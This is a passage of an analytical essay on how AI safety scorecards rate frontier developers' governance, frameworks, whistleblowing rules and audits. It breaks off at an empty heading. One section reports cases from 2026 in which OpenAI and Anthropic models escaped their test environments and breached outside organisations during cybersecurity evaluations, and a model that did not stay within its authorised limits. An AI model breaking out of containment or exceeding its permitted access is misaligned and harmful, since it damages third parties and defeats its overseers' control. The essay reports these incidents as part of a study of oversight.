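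Stelling and colleagues explain Meta's narrow lead in their ranking mostly by what each scorecard covers. SaferAI reads only safety frameworks, while AI Lab Watch and the Index also count safety research and the reports that companies publish about individual models. Google DeepMind does well on that wider evidence, but its framework relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary" than Meta's, which commits more explicitly to modelling risks and monitoring models after release.

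The two scorecards produce different results even when they cover the same subject, so scope can't be the whole explanation. The Index's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's four headings and covers the same kind of document. In winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind 2.45 in that domain and Meta 1.62.

Different weights could reverse SaferAI's order. SaferAI scored Google DeepMind above Meta under only one heading, risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. If that heading counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter, with the other three sharing the rest equally, Google DeepMind would come out slightly ahead. But even if only risk treatment counted, the gap would be 7 points out of 100, while the reviewers' gap of 0.83 is about a fifth of the grade scale. The scales aren't equivalent, so the comparison is rough, but weights alone probably don't explain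 a gap that wide.

The remaining explanation is measurement. The raters seem to have noticed much the same things about the frameworks. SaferAI and the Institute both credit Meta for detailed risk modelling and for defining danger by outcomes, and both credit Google DeepMind for covering more kinds of risk. They must have disagreed about how good those provisions were. SaferAI marks down optional wording as a rule, while the Index's reviewers are free to forgive it. The reviewers also counted against Meta its narrow coverage and its lack of a clear procedure for halting development.

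### Two meanings of governance

The Index and SaferAI rank Google DeepMind's governance differently because their governance scores mostly cover different subjects. Whistleblowing, the one large subject they share, makes up most of the Index's governance grade but only about 3% of SaferAI's governance score. Most of SaferAI's score concerns committees, risk officers, audits and the board, which the Index counts under Safety Frameworks.

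Google DeepMind benefits when a scorecard counts survey answers. It described its whistleblowing rules in detail in the survey for the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and the institute reports that the company received the highest assessment for quality on that basis. Those answers couldn't raise its SaferAI rating, because SaferAI doesn't count survey answers.

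Even on whistleblowing, the scorecards can give almost opposite results. The next table compares SaferAI's marks for a culture of speaking up with the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 scores for the quality of whistleblowing policies.

| Company | SaferAI, speaking up | Index, policy quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 5.7 |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 25% | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 5.6 |
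| Meta | 10% or less | 4.7 |

xAI drops from second to last, and Google DeepMind rises from the bottom to second. This is a measurement disagreement. xAI's framework promises to protect staff who report breaches, including those who go to government agencies about imminent threats to the public, and SaferAI gave it credit for that promise. The Institute looked for the working parts of a policy, such as who investigates a report and how quickly, and found almost nothing. OpenAI's position is the reverse. Its framework mentions a whistleblowing policy without promising that the company won't retaliate, but the policy itself is public and fairly detailed.

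The scorecards' different dates also explain some of the gap. The Institute's scores are more recent than SaferAI's, and xAI, which had described its whistleblowing arrangements in the winter survey, didn't answer the summer one. Berg and colleagues could mostly ignore timing because they compared ratings from the same year. For AI developers, a few months can make a big difference. Between the winter and summer editions of the Index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

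### The test of OpenAI's advisory group

SaferAI and the Index's reviewers appear to contradict each other on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having the group, while the Index's reviewers object that leadership can override it.

The two raters agree on the facts, and their assessments seem to conflict only because they cover different aspects of oversight. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having a group that advises management. They gave it only 50% on the separate criterion of challenging management, citing the same weakness as the Index's reviewers.

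The scorecards also weight this issue differently. If OpenAI made the group independent enough to raise its mark for challenge from 50% to 90%, the company's SaferAI total would rise by about a third of a point. An Index reviewer who considers the override a serious flaw can lower the whole Safety Frameworks grade because of it. Someone who wants to know whether OpenAI's safety advisers can stop a release will learn more from the 50% mark and the written criticism than from either company total.

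### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute gathered only some of their evidence separately, so agreement between their ratings is weaker confirmation than if they had gathered all of it separately. The Institute's Index takes its indicators for Safety Frameworks from SaferAI. The winter 2025 report says that reviewers did all the scoring, but it also describes the "comprehensive analysis" in that domain as SaferAI's work.

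The reviewers can correct SaferAI's judgement, and they evidently reached a different one for Google DeepMind and Meta. They are less likely to notice an issue that SaferAI's headings leave out. For instance, SaferAI has no governance criterion on who can dismiss members of a safety committee. A reviewer could still raise this, but the evidence isn't organised to draw attention to it.

SaferAI's overall scores and the Index's Safety Frameworks scores rank the five companies in the same order, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. The rank correlation is 0.9, compared with 0.67 for governance, where the two scorecards use mostly separate evidence. Five companies are too few for this difference to prove much, but the scorecards agree most closely where they share headings and evidence, as one would expect if that overlap made their results more similar.

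The overlap is limited because Safety Frameworks is only one of six equally weighted domains in a company's overall Index score. The agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI lead on governance is more informative, because one rater assessed whistleblowing policies and legal structure while the other assessed the text of the frameworks. Both raters still depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so a company that writes more about itself may do better with both.

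AI Lab Watch and the Index are not fully independent of each other, because the Index uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research as evidence for its Existential Safety domain. Both place Google DeepMind far above Meta, but that agreement shouldn't automatically outweigh SaferAI's different result, since the two scorecards relied partly on the same research papers.

### Whether the scorecards complement each other

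Stelling and colleagues argue that the different assessments "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different dimensions of safety practice. Google DeepMind's results largely support this. Its framework contains few firm promises and names no body that can stop a release, but the company also publishes a lot of safety research and has whistleblowing rules that look good on paper but aren't public. These findings are compatible, and a reader with only one scorecard would miss some of them.

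The opposing view is that ordinary readers can't do this work. A journalist can truthfully report that Meta is slightly ahead of Google DeepMind or far behind it, depending on which scorecard they use. Berg and colleagues warn that disagreement among ESG raters also weakens companies' incentive to improve, by sending mixed signals about which actions the market will reward. A chief executive could respond by working towards one rating and neglecting whatever it doesn't measure.

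Google DeepMind would have to make much the same oversight changes to satisfy SaferAI or the Institute, even though they rank it differently. SaferAI gave the company zero for an executive risk officer and 10% each for internal and external audit. The Institute ranks it two places higher on governance but also asks it to appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit.

The argument that the scorecards complement each other is weakest for Safety Frameworks. There, the raters judged the same kind of document under the same headings, yet SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind and the Institute's reviewers put Meta well behind. SaferAI publishes its reasons for every mark, but the Institute publishes only a summary of its reviewers' reasons, so a reader can't tell which judgement is better founded. On most other points, a reader can reconcile the scorecards by ignoring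 the totals and comparing individual marks, though this takes much more work than reading a single score.

Forcing raters to use one method would remove the confusion, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standard ESG ratings because they would fix an imperfect measure in place, discourage research into better ones and make the result easier for companies to manipulate. In *Aggregate Confusion*, a later summary of the research, Berg (2025) expects ESG raters to go on disagreeing because, unlike credit raters, they have no single measurable outcome to predict. He does see a benefit in standardising what companies disclose. A disclosure standard for AI developers could require Google DeepMind to publish the whistleblowing rules it described to the Institute, so that any rater or employee could judge the same text.

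## Whether a good score means oversight works in practice

SaferAI gave OpenAI and Naver 90% each for having a board committee that oversees risk. But directors at either company would stop a dangerous release only if the company does what it promised, the committee has enough power to influence the decision, and its involvement leads to a safer decision than management would have made alone.

Larkfield, the invented developer with the advisory safety committee, could fail at any of these points. It could skip the committee's review because a launch was urgent, or hold the review and let the chief executive ignore it. Or the committee could approve a dangerous model because it relied on poor tests, and the chief executive could follow its advice. A rater who read only Larkfield's framework would give it the same mark in all three cases. A mark can also be too low, since another developer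 might have an excellent committee that it never describes in public.

### What the raters concede

Stelling and colleagues accept that their marks can be too high or too low in these ways. They write that outsiders can't tell which it is without independent audits.

They also assess whether a process exists, not how good it is. A company can score well for setting capability thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or for promising outside audits even if it then hires auditors with too little expertise or independence. SaferAI would need internal documents and data on how well the safeguards perform to detect either problem.

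The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. The summer 2026 edition of its scorecard also concludes that reassuring statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Reviewers could compare policies with events on whistleblowing, and they found the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba inconsistent with the companies' policies, although some of the disputes involved had little to do with AI safety.

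In its defence, SaferAI says it chose practices that companies ought to document publicly. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but SaferAI considers that exposure part of the accountability that frameworks exist to provide. A low score therefore means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

This is a good reason to mark down a company that publishes little, but a weaker reason to trust one that publishes a lot. Some invented numbers show how much a good score might be worth as evidence. Suppose that 50 out of 100 developers have oversight that works, and that 30 of those 50 publish strong commitments. Suppose 15 of the other 50 do so too. The chance that a developer with a good score has working oversight is then:

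30 ÷ (30 + 15) = 67%

That is better than the 50% a reader would have assumed without the score, but one in three high scorers would still have oversight that doesn't work. SaferAI warns that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. If 25 of the 50 weak developers earned high scores this way, only 30 of the 55 high scorers, or 55%, would have oversight that works, which is only slightly better than the 50% assumed without the score.

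Whether good oversight leads to safer decisions is uncertain too. Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap between the median company and the peer ceiling could improve safety substantially, but they state that this assumes better frameworks go with lower risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a field without a stable scientific consensus, in which developers' emerging practices often conflict with established risk management. Three of its 29 authors are from SaferAI and another, Robert Trager, sits on the Institute's panel, so people close to both scorecards share the doubt. The paper leaves out risk governance to keep its scope manageable.

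### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and limitations. Stelling and colleagues cite this as a failure to follow through, because xAI's framework had committed the company to sharing evaluation results.

An earlier draft of the framework also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final version, which xAI published in August, omitted them.

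xAI could answer that a draft is not a commitment, and that it had learned the thresholds were badly set. SaferAI allows for explanations of this kind when companies revise their frameworks. But it also points out that outsiders can't distinguish learning from backsliding unless a company publishes its reasons, and that this matters more when the change comes close to an important release. xAI's framework names no committee that might have objected, so nobody outside the company knows whose objection to look for.

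SaferAI gave xAI's August framework only 10% for its rules on deciding whether to go ahead with a model, the joint lowest mark, which fits what happened. Yet it gave the framework 75% for public disclosure about risks, the joint highest, a few weeks after xAI had released a model without a model card. The 75% describes the framework's text accurately, but it doesn't account for the missing model card, which was the most relevant evidence of what xAI would publish with its next model.

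### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's case is different because the company changed its promise openly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced the unilateral promise to pause if safeguards fell short with commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
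| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

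"Highly capable" here currently means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

Neither promise to delay applies when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is also when a company would feel the most pressure to release. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on competitors' risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it, but they could approve every such decision.

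Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had expected its capability thresholds to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't establish that the risk was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the safeguards it would need for later models might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, that found security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

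The policy also argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen. It also said it could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

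The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

That conclusion goes too far, because an earlier part of the same policy seems to have changed what Anthropic did. The company says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. By its own account, Anthropic kept a commitment whose cost it considered reasonable and withdrew one it expected to be very expensive. The critics still have a point, because a commitment is most useful when keeping it is expensive.

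The oversight bodies' part in the decision is harder to assess. Under the old policy, according to Stelling and colleagues, the board approved changes and the company consulted the Trust. Version 3.0 keeps that arrangement, with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposing changes. If Anthropic followed its rules, the board approved the end of the pause pledge and the Trust had a chance to comment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who defended the result, preferring flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

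The directors may have weighed a hard question and agreed with management, which would be oversight working properly, or they may have just approved what management wanted. The published rules and SaferAI's mark would be the same either way. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know what the trustees advised and whether anyone asked for changes.

Version 3.0 also contains promises that earn credit before they apply. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its current models did not yet require such a review, though it was piloting the process. Reviewers are subject to strict rules; for example, they cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish any conclusions they reach, apart from confidential information.

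The timing is weaker. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, not with each release. The reviewers receive a report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and by then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, so they may be criticising a decision that has already taken effect. Anthropic says it will try to move their review ahead of the board's.

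### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left their test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and entered the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that a research model it used only internally was mainly responsible.

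Hugging Face had already detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* dates Hugging Face's public disclosure to 16 July, five days before OpenAI's. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The public therefore first heard of the incident from the victim rather than through any reporting channel that a scorecard assesses.

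Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If any of these breaches happened before the Index's evidence cut-off of 3 June, the panel graded Anthropic without knowing about them.

OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August after checking its account with the security company CrowdStrike and other outside advisers. OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

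If staff didn't recognise a warning sign, the Safety Advisory Group had nothing to review, and the fault lay in monitoring. If someone recognised it and a manager carried on, judging oversight requires knowing whether the concern reached the advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. A useful account of the incident would give the date each body first heard of a warning and describe what it did next.

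The incident also happened during a test rather than a release, and the scorecards cover that stage less well. Much of the debate about oversight concerns who can stop a release, but a committee with an absolute veto over public launches might never have been asked whether a test was safe to run.

The Institute's reviewers had noticed a related weakness before the incident became public. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the Institute recommended that the company assess the risks of such use beforehand. The Institute could make this criticism partly because OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use.

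### A release that OpenAI cancelled

A company's decision not to release a model looks like better evidence of working oversight than a good score. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

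The tests evidently affected the decision, but management might have made it alone, management might have accepted a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group to delay, or the board's committee might have overruled management's wish to go ahead. Only the last would show that somebody independent could stop a release against management's wishes.

Executives with no particular interest in safety might have made the same choice for commercial reasons. After a summer of incidents, OpenAI could have lost customers by releasing a model known to exceed its limits. A harder test of oversight would be a delay that the chief executive opposed and that made the company give up a launch it expected to do well.

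### Did the scores predict any of this?

On a simple count, the scores seem to have predicted the opposite of what happened. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had entered outside systems, and they have the two highest overall scores in SaferAI's ratings and in the Index. The chance that two companies picked at random from the Index's nine would be its top two is 1 in 36, or about 3%.

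Good governance is an unlikely cause of the incidents at these two companies. Both build very capable models, which are better at getting into other systems, and both test them extensively. The Index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because of the breadth of its tests, and each additional test is another opportunity for something to go wrong. Both companies also share more information than most of their competitors, according to the Index, so outsiders are more likely to hear about their failures.

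Two invented companies show how misleading a count can be:

| | Risky tests | Incidents | Incidents per 100 tests | Incidents made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Company B | 50 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Company B is ten times as likely to have an incident in any one test, but its public record is spotless.

Mistral, which came last in the Index, told Axios that the Institute's approach penalises companies that publish their models' weights, which let customers add their own safety controls and outsiders examine the models. Open weights do allow scrutiny that a closed company can refuse, but only after release, when the company can no longer recall the model. That scrutiny also doesn't reveal whether anyone at Mistral could have stopped the release.

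A low mark on one relevant criterion is weak evidence that a scorecard predicted the trouble. SaferAI gave OpenAI 10%, the lowest mark of any company, for stating how secure its models must be at each level of capability, a criterion that concerns preventing theft of a model or its escape from the company's control. But with 65 criteria and 12 companies, random marks without ties would put each company last on about five criteria, so after any incident a reader could probably find one that seemed relevant.

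More data of the same kind would help only slowly. With nine companies, a rank correlation between scores and safety records must reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A true correlation of 0.3 would still be worth knowing about, but a study of nine companies would miss it roughly four times out of five. Later editions add scores mostly for the same companies, so they provide few independent cases.

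### A study that could give an answer

A fair test of whether scores predict outcomes would use scores that nobody could adjust afterwards. SaferAI and the Institute already publish theirs, but researchers would also have to choose in advance which scores should predict which outcomes. SaferAI's scores for advice and challenge, audit, and board oversight would be a better choice than its total score, which depends mostly on other criteria.

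An outside party would then count the outcomes for two or three years, using the same definitions at every company and without knowing the scores. It would need access to internal records, because companies differ in how much they report publicly. It would have to record near misses as well as incidents, and count each company's tests and releases so that it could calculate rates. It would also need to compare each company with others whose models are about as capable, or with the company's own earlier records.

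Incidents may be too rare to reveal much in that time. Objections are probably more common, and they are closer to what oversight bodies do. For each objection, the outside party could record who made it, who received it, whether the decision changed, and what happened afterwards.

Counts of overruled objections would need careful interpretation. A company where management overruled four out of ten objections may have better oversight than one where nobody dared to object. An overruled objection could also have been wrong, so the researchers would need to ask experts who had not been told the outcome whether each objection was reasonable given the evidence available at the time.

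Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy already requires some of the records needed to judge whether oversight works. The board receives internal feedback on each risk report and quarterly updates on reports of possible policy violations by staff, including those the company could not substantiate. Researchers with access to these records could compare the reviewers' objections with the decisions that followed.

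## How companies respond to ratings, and the move to required audits

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute can't force a developer to act on a bad grade by fining it or delaying a release, so their ratings matter only if they influence people the company depends on. An engineer with several job offers might turn down an employer that got an F. An investor, or a bank choosing a model, might ask why the developer has no auditor. A legislator might copy a criterion from the ratings into a bill.

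Ratings can also help people inside a company who already want change, because both organisations publish specific gaps to fix. At Larkfield, the invented developer whose chief executive overruled its safety committee, a researcher who wants a board risk committee could take SaferAI's comments to the directors and point to competitors that have one. This could work even if no customer or investor had read the scorecard.

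### Evidence from environmental ratings

Research on older ratings gives some reason to expect companies to respond to being rated. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied several hundred companies with environmental ratings from KLD, an agency that helped investors choose "socially responsible" companies. KLD had expanded its coverage, so some companies were rated for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest response from poorly rated companies, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving.

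Companies that KLD rated poorly tended to cut their toxic emissions more than companies it rated well or didn't rate, according to Chicago Booth's summary of the research. The comparison with unrated companies matters because a company with an unusually bad record will often improve whether or not it is rated.

Sharkey and Bromley (2015) found that rating a company can also affect its peers. Using the pollution figures that manufacturers must report to the government, they found that rated companies cut their emissions even more when KLD also rated their peers. Having rated peers could also affect companies without a rating. A scorecard that covers a whole industry may therefore achieve more than the same scrutiny of one company. But these peer effects also make the impact of ratings harder to measure, since researchers can no longer use unrated companies to see what would have happened without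 the ratings.

Good ratings may have the opposite effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of KLD's early ratings from the 1990s, which found that favourable ratings led companies to perform worse. The two results are compatible, since ratings could push the worst companies to improve while letting the best ones relax. Anthropic, which leads both scorecards, withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026. That fits the pattern, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and one case can't show whether its ratings contributed.

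The environmental results may not carry over to AI. Manufacturers report their emissions separately from any rating, so researchers can check whether conduct changed. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent is often the next grade from the same rater. Researchers also lack a good comparison group, because the scorecards already cover most of the leading companies. The cost of improving also varies widely. A company can name a risk committee quickly and at little cost, but delaying a release while a competitor launches could be very expensive. If Chatterji and Toffel are right about costs, ratings should lead more companies to form committees than to delay releases.

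A crude version of their test, applied to the AI Safety Index, gives the opposite result. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, the overall scores of the three highest-rated companies fell by an average of 0.04 points. The average change for the other five was:

(0.22 − 0.24 − 0.11 − 0.52 − 0.55) ÷ 5 = −0.24

Only Meta's rating improved. But the panel seems to have become stricter about missing evidence between the two editions, which would have lowered the ratings of the low-rated companies most. So the figures don't show that the ratings backfired or that the companies' conduct got worse.

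### What AI developers have changed

The easiest effect to trace is the information companies give in the Institute's survey, because they wouldn't have written those answers otherwise. OpenAI disclosed in its 2026 answers that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Google DeepMind has used the survey to describe its unpublished whistleblowing rules. These answers give outsiders more to examine, even if the companies have changed nothing internally.

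But companies can stop responding. Five of the nine companies responded in 2026, and xAI did not, after taking part in all three earlier editions. The reason could be its poor grades, its acquisition by SpaceX or neglect.

Other changes followed the ratings, but it is unclear whether the ratings caused them. OpenAI was once the only company with a published whistleblowing policy, according to Mreža's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, a Croatian article that appears to describe the summer 2025 Index. By summer 2026, Anthropic had published one too. The Index has an indicator for publishing such a policy, but in the meantime California had also passed SB 53, which has its own rules on whistleblowing. Anthropic may also simply have followed OpenAI's example. Its governance grade did not improve on the one it received in summer 2025.

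Meta's April 2026 framework raises the same difficulty. In it, Meta promises to publish a specification of how its models should behave and tests of whether they do. The Index gives credit for such documents, and Meta had none. But Anthropic and OpenAI already publish them, and the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give one to regulators. Meta declined to sign the Code, so the Code is a slightly less likely reason for the promise, but still a possible one.

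The link to legislation is much clearer for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI released it on the day the Illinois House passed an AI safety bill and designed it to align with the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The Future of Life Institute also connects the fuller 2026 frameworks with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

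After finishing last in the Index, Mistral told AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, said his organisation had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without a response. Even if the Index treats downloadable models unfairly, Mistral could have published who approves a release and who can stop it.

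The same article shows that press coverage can be an unreliable source of pressure. It lists DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but the Institute ranked Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth, so a customer who relied on the article would have blamed the wrong company.

### Writing for the criteria, and promising less

A company that responds to a rating may improve its paperwork more than its conduct. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel compared KLD's environmental ratings, which listed "strengths" and "concerns", with companies' records. Companies with more concerns had slightly more pollution and more regulatory violations in later years, but strengths didn't accurately predict either.

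Most of SaferAI's criteria resemble KLD's strengths, because they give credit for good practices that a company describes. Evidence that a company retaliated against staff, or released a model without the test results it had promised, is closer to KLD's concerns. If AI developers resemble the companies KLD rated, a bad record may be more informative than a well-written framework.

SaferAI publishes its criteria and its reasons for each mark, so a company can work out which clauses earn the most. Suppose Larkfield names three directors as a risk committee and describes their duties as fully as OpenAI or Naver, which both received 90% for this. Its total rises by:

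0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 points

That is more than the gap between Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The directors might meet twice a year and never hear about an objection to a release. Still, the clause gives staff a committee to appeal to and gives an auditor a reason to ask for the minutes.

SaferAI gives companies higher marks for firmly worded commitments, but laws that punish companies for breaking their own frameworks encourage vague ones. A cautious lawyer would prefer a promise to "consider halting" training, because almost anything the company does will comply with it.

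Illinois's new law makes this choice more pressing. From January 2027, Senate Bill 315 bars developers from materially misrepresenting their compliance with their frameworks, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and for them one maximum penalty would be less than 0.6% of a year's revenue. Private citizens can't sue under the law. Companies might worry more about the embarrassment of a public case than about the money.

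Liability is a plausible motive for making frameworks vaguer, but it is hard to tell whether companies have already weakened their promises because of it. In August 2025, a month before California's governor signed SB 53, xAI weakened its promise to notify law enforcement. It may have seen the law coming, or it may have wanted more freedom for other reasons. Anthropic gave reasons other than liability for ending its pause pledge.

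### What an audit adds to a scorecard

An auditor can examine evidence that a rater never sees. If Larkfield's framework promises that a committee will review every major release, SaferAI can score the promise, but an auditor can ask for the committee's records and check whether it met before a release. The next table compares the scorecards with two newer arrangements.

| | Scorecards | Illinois audits | White House accord |
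|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public documents, plus survey answers for the Index | Includes confidential company information | Controls, monitoring and detection systems inside the company |
| Who picks the assessor | The rater appoints its own staff or panel | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | The rater | The developer | Presumably the developer |
| Authority | None over the company | State law requires an annual audit | A voluntary commitment |
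| Who receives the results | The public | State officials, with a redacted summary for the public | A board committee |
| Consequence of a bad result | Bad publicity | Possible penalties if the company broke the law | The board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

The auditor has much better access than a scorecard publisher but, like the outside testers whom developers pay, may depend on the developer for future work. SaferAI doesn't rely on Google for business, so it can give the company a poor mark without risking that income. Public scorecards could therefore remain useful after audits begin, particularly for judging whether a company's promises are worth auditing.

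### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers' safety practices. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the audits start in 2028, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The requirement covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in revenue. It applies even to developers based outside Illinois if people in the state can use their models, according to Mondaq.

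The auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework. The auditor would catch Larkfield if it skipped a promised committee meeting, but would probably pass it if the chief executive overruled the committee's objections, because the framework allows that. The law requires frameworks to describe internal governance and how the company uses independent third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks and safeguards, but the company largely decides how strong its commitments are.

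Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic's policy already provided for an outside compliance review about once a year, so the new duty will probably require less new work from it than from a company without such reviews. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI will probably have to change more, because their frameworks described no audits when the Index's reviewers read them in June 2026.

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances as advocates say it’s only the first step* (2026). The revenue threshold largely answers this objection, unless big customers start demanding the same audits from small suppliers.

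TechNet, a technology industry group, had a better argument. Its representative told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Vaguer frameworks make this problem worse. If Larkfield promises "adequate" safeguards, its auditor must decide what that means or accept the company's interpretation. Later amendments clarified who may audit and what an audit should include, and the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, thought specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News.

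The two law summaries differ on how much officials will see. According to National Law Review, the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General will receive full reports, while the public will see only redacted summaries. Hunton's wording suggests that officials may also receive only the redacted version. Regulators who can't read the original can't judge whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a serious failure.

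The Index's panel welcomed the audit requirement but cautioned that it would matter only if rigorously enforced, according to the Future of Life Institute. Otherwise, a company could treat it as a formality. The first audit year doesn't begin until 2028, so even with good enforcement the law won't produce evidence for some time.

California's AB 1405 deals with auditors through a state register. A register can make auditors easier to identify and, depending on its rules, exclude unsuitable ones. It doesn't by itself stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors.

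### The White House accord

In September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

The accord has four layers, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes in detail. Companies commit to controls on their models during training and use, including some to keep models from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an external auditor or evaluator each check whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives reports from both.

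In principle, this would fill several gaps the scorecards identified. Google DeepMind would get the independent audit that the Institute requested, and xAI would get both an auditor and a board committee. Directors would also hear from the auditor directly, so a chief executive couldn't keep bad findings from them as easily as Larkfield's chief executive could. The committee is responsible for making sure the company fixes problems, but that doesn't necessarily give it the power to stop a release.

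The accord's auditor checks whether safeguards work as intended, while the Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed its framework. If Larkfield followed every step of its procedure but its filter missed a third of dangerous requests, it could pass in Illinois and fail under the accord.

On 6 November, more than five weeks after the signing, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the accord for leaving the auditor's role undefined. The accord doesn't specify who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could later audit them, or an auditor could accept a scope so narrow that it excluded the main risks. Two companies could then meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

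Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from the stricter qualifications she recommends. Her criticism is still sound, and it is stronger because the government neither appoints the auditors nor prescribes a testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the audited companies will help decide what a good audit is. Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial ties before they start, explain their methods and submit to outside quality reviews. These requirements would make companies' audits easier to compare.

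### Evaluators inside the companies

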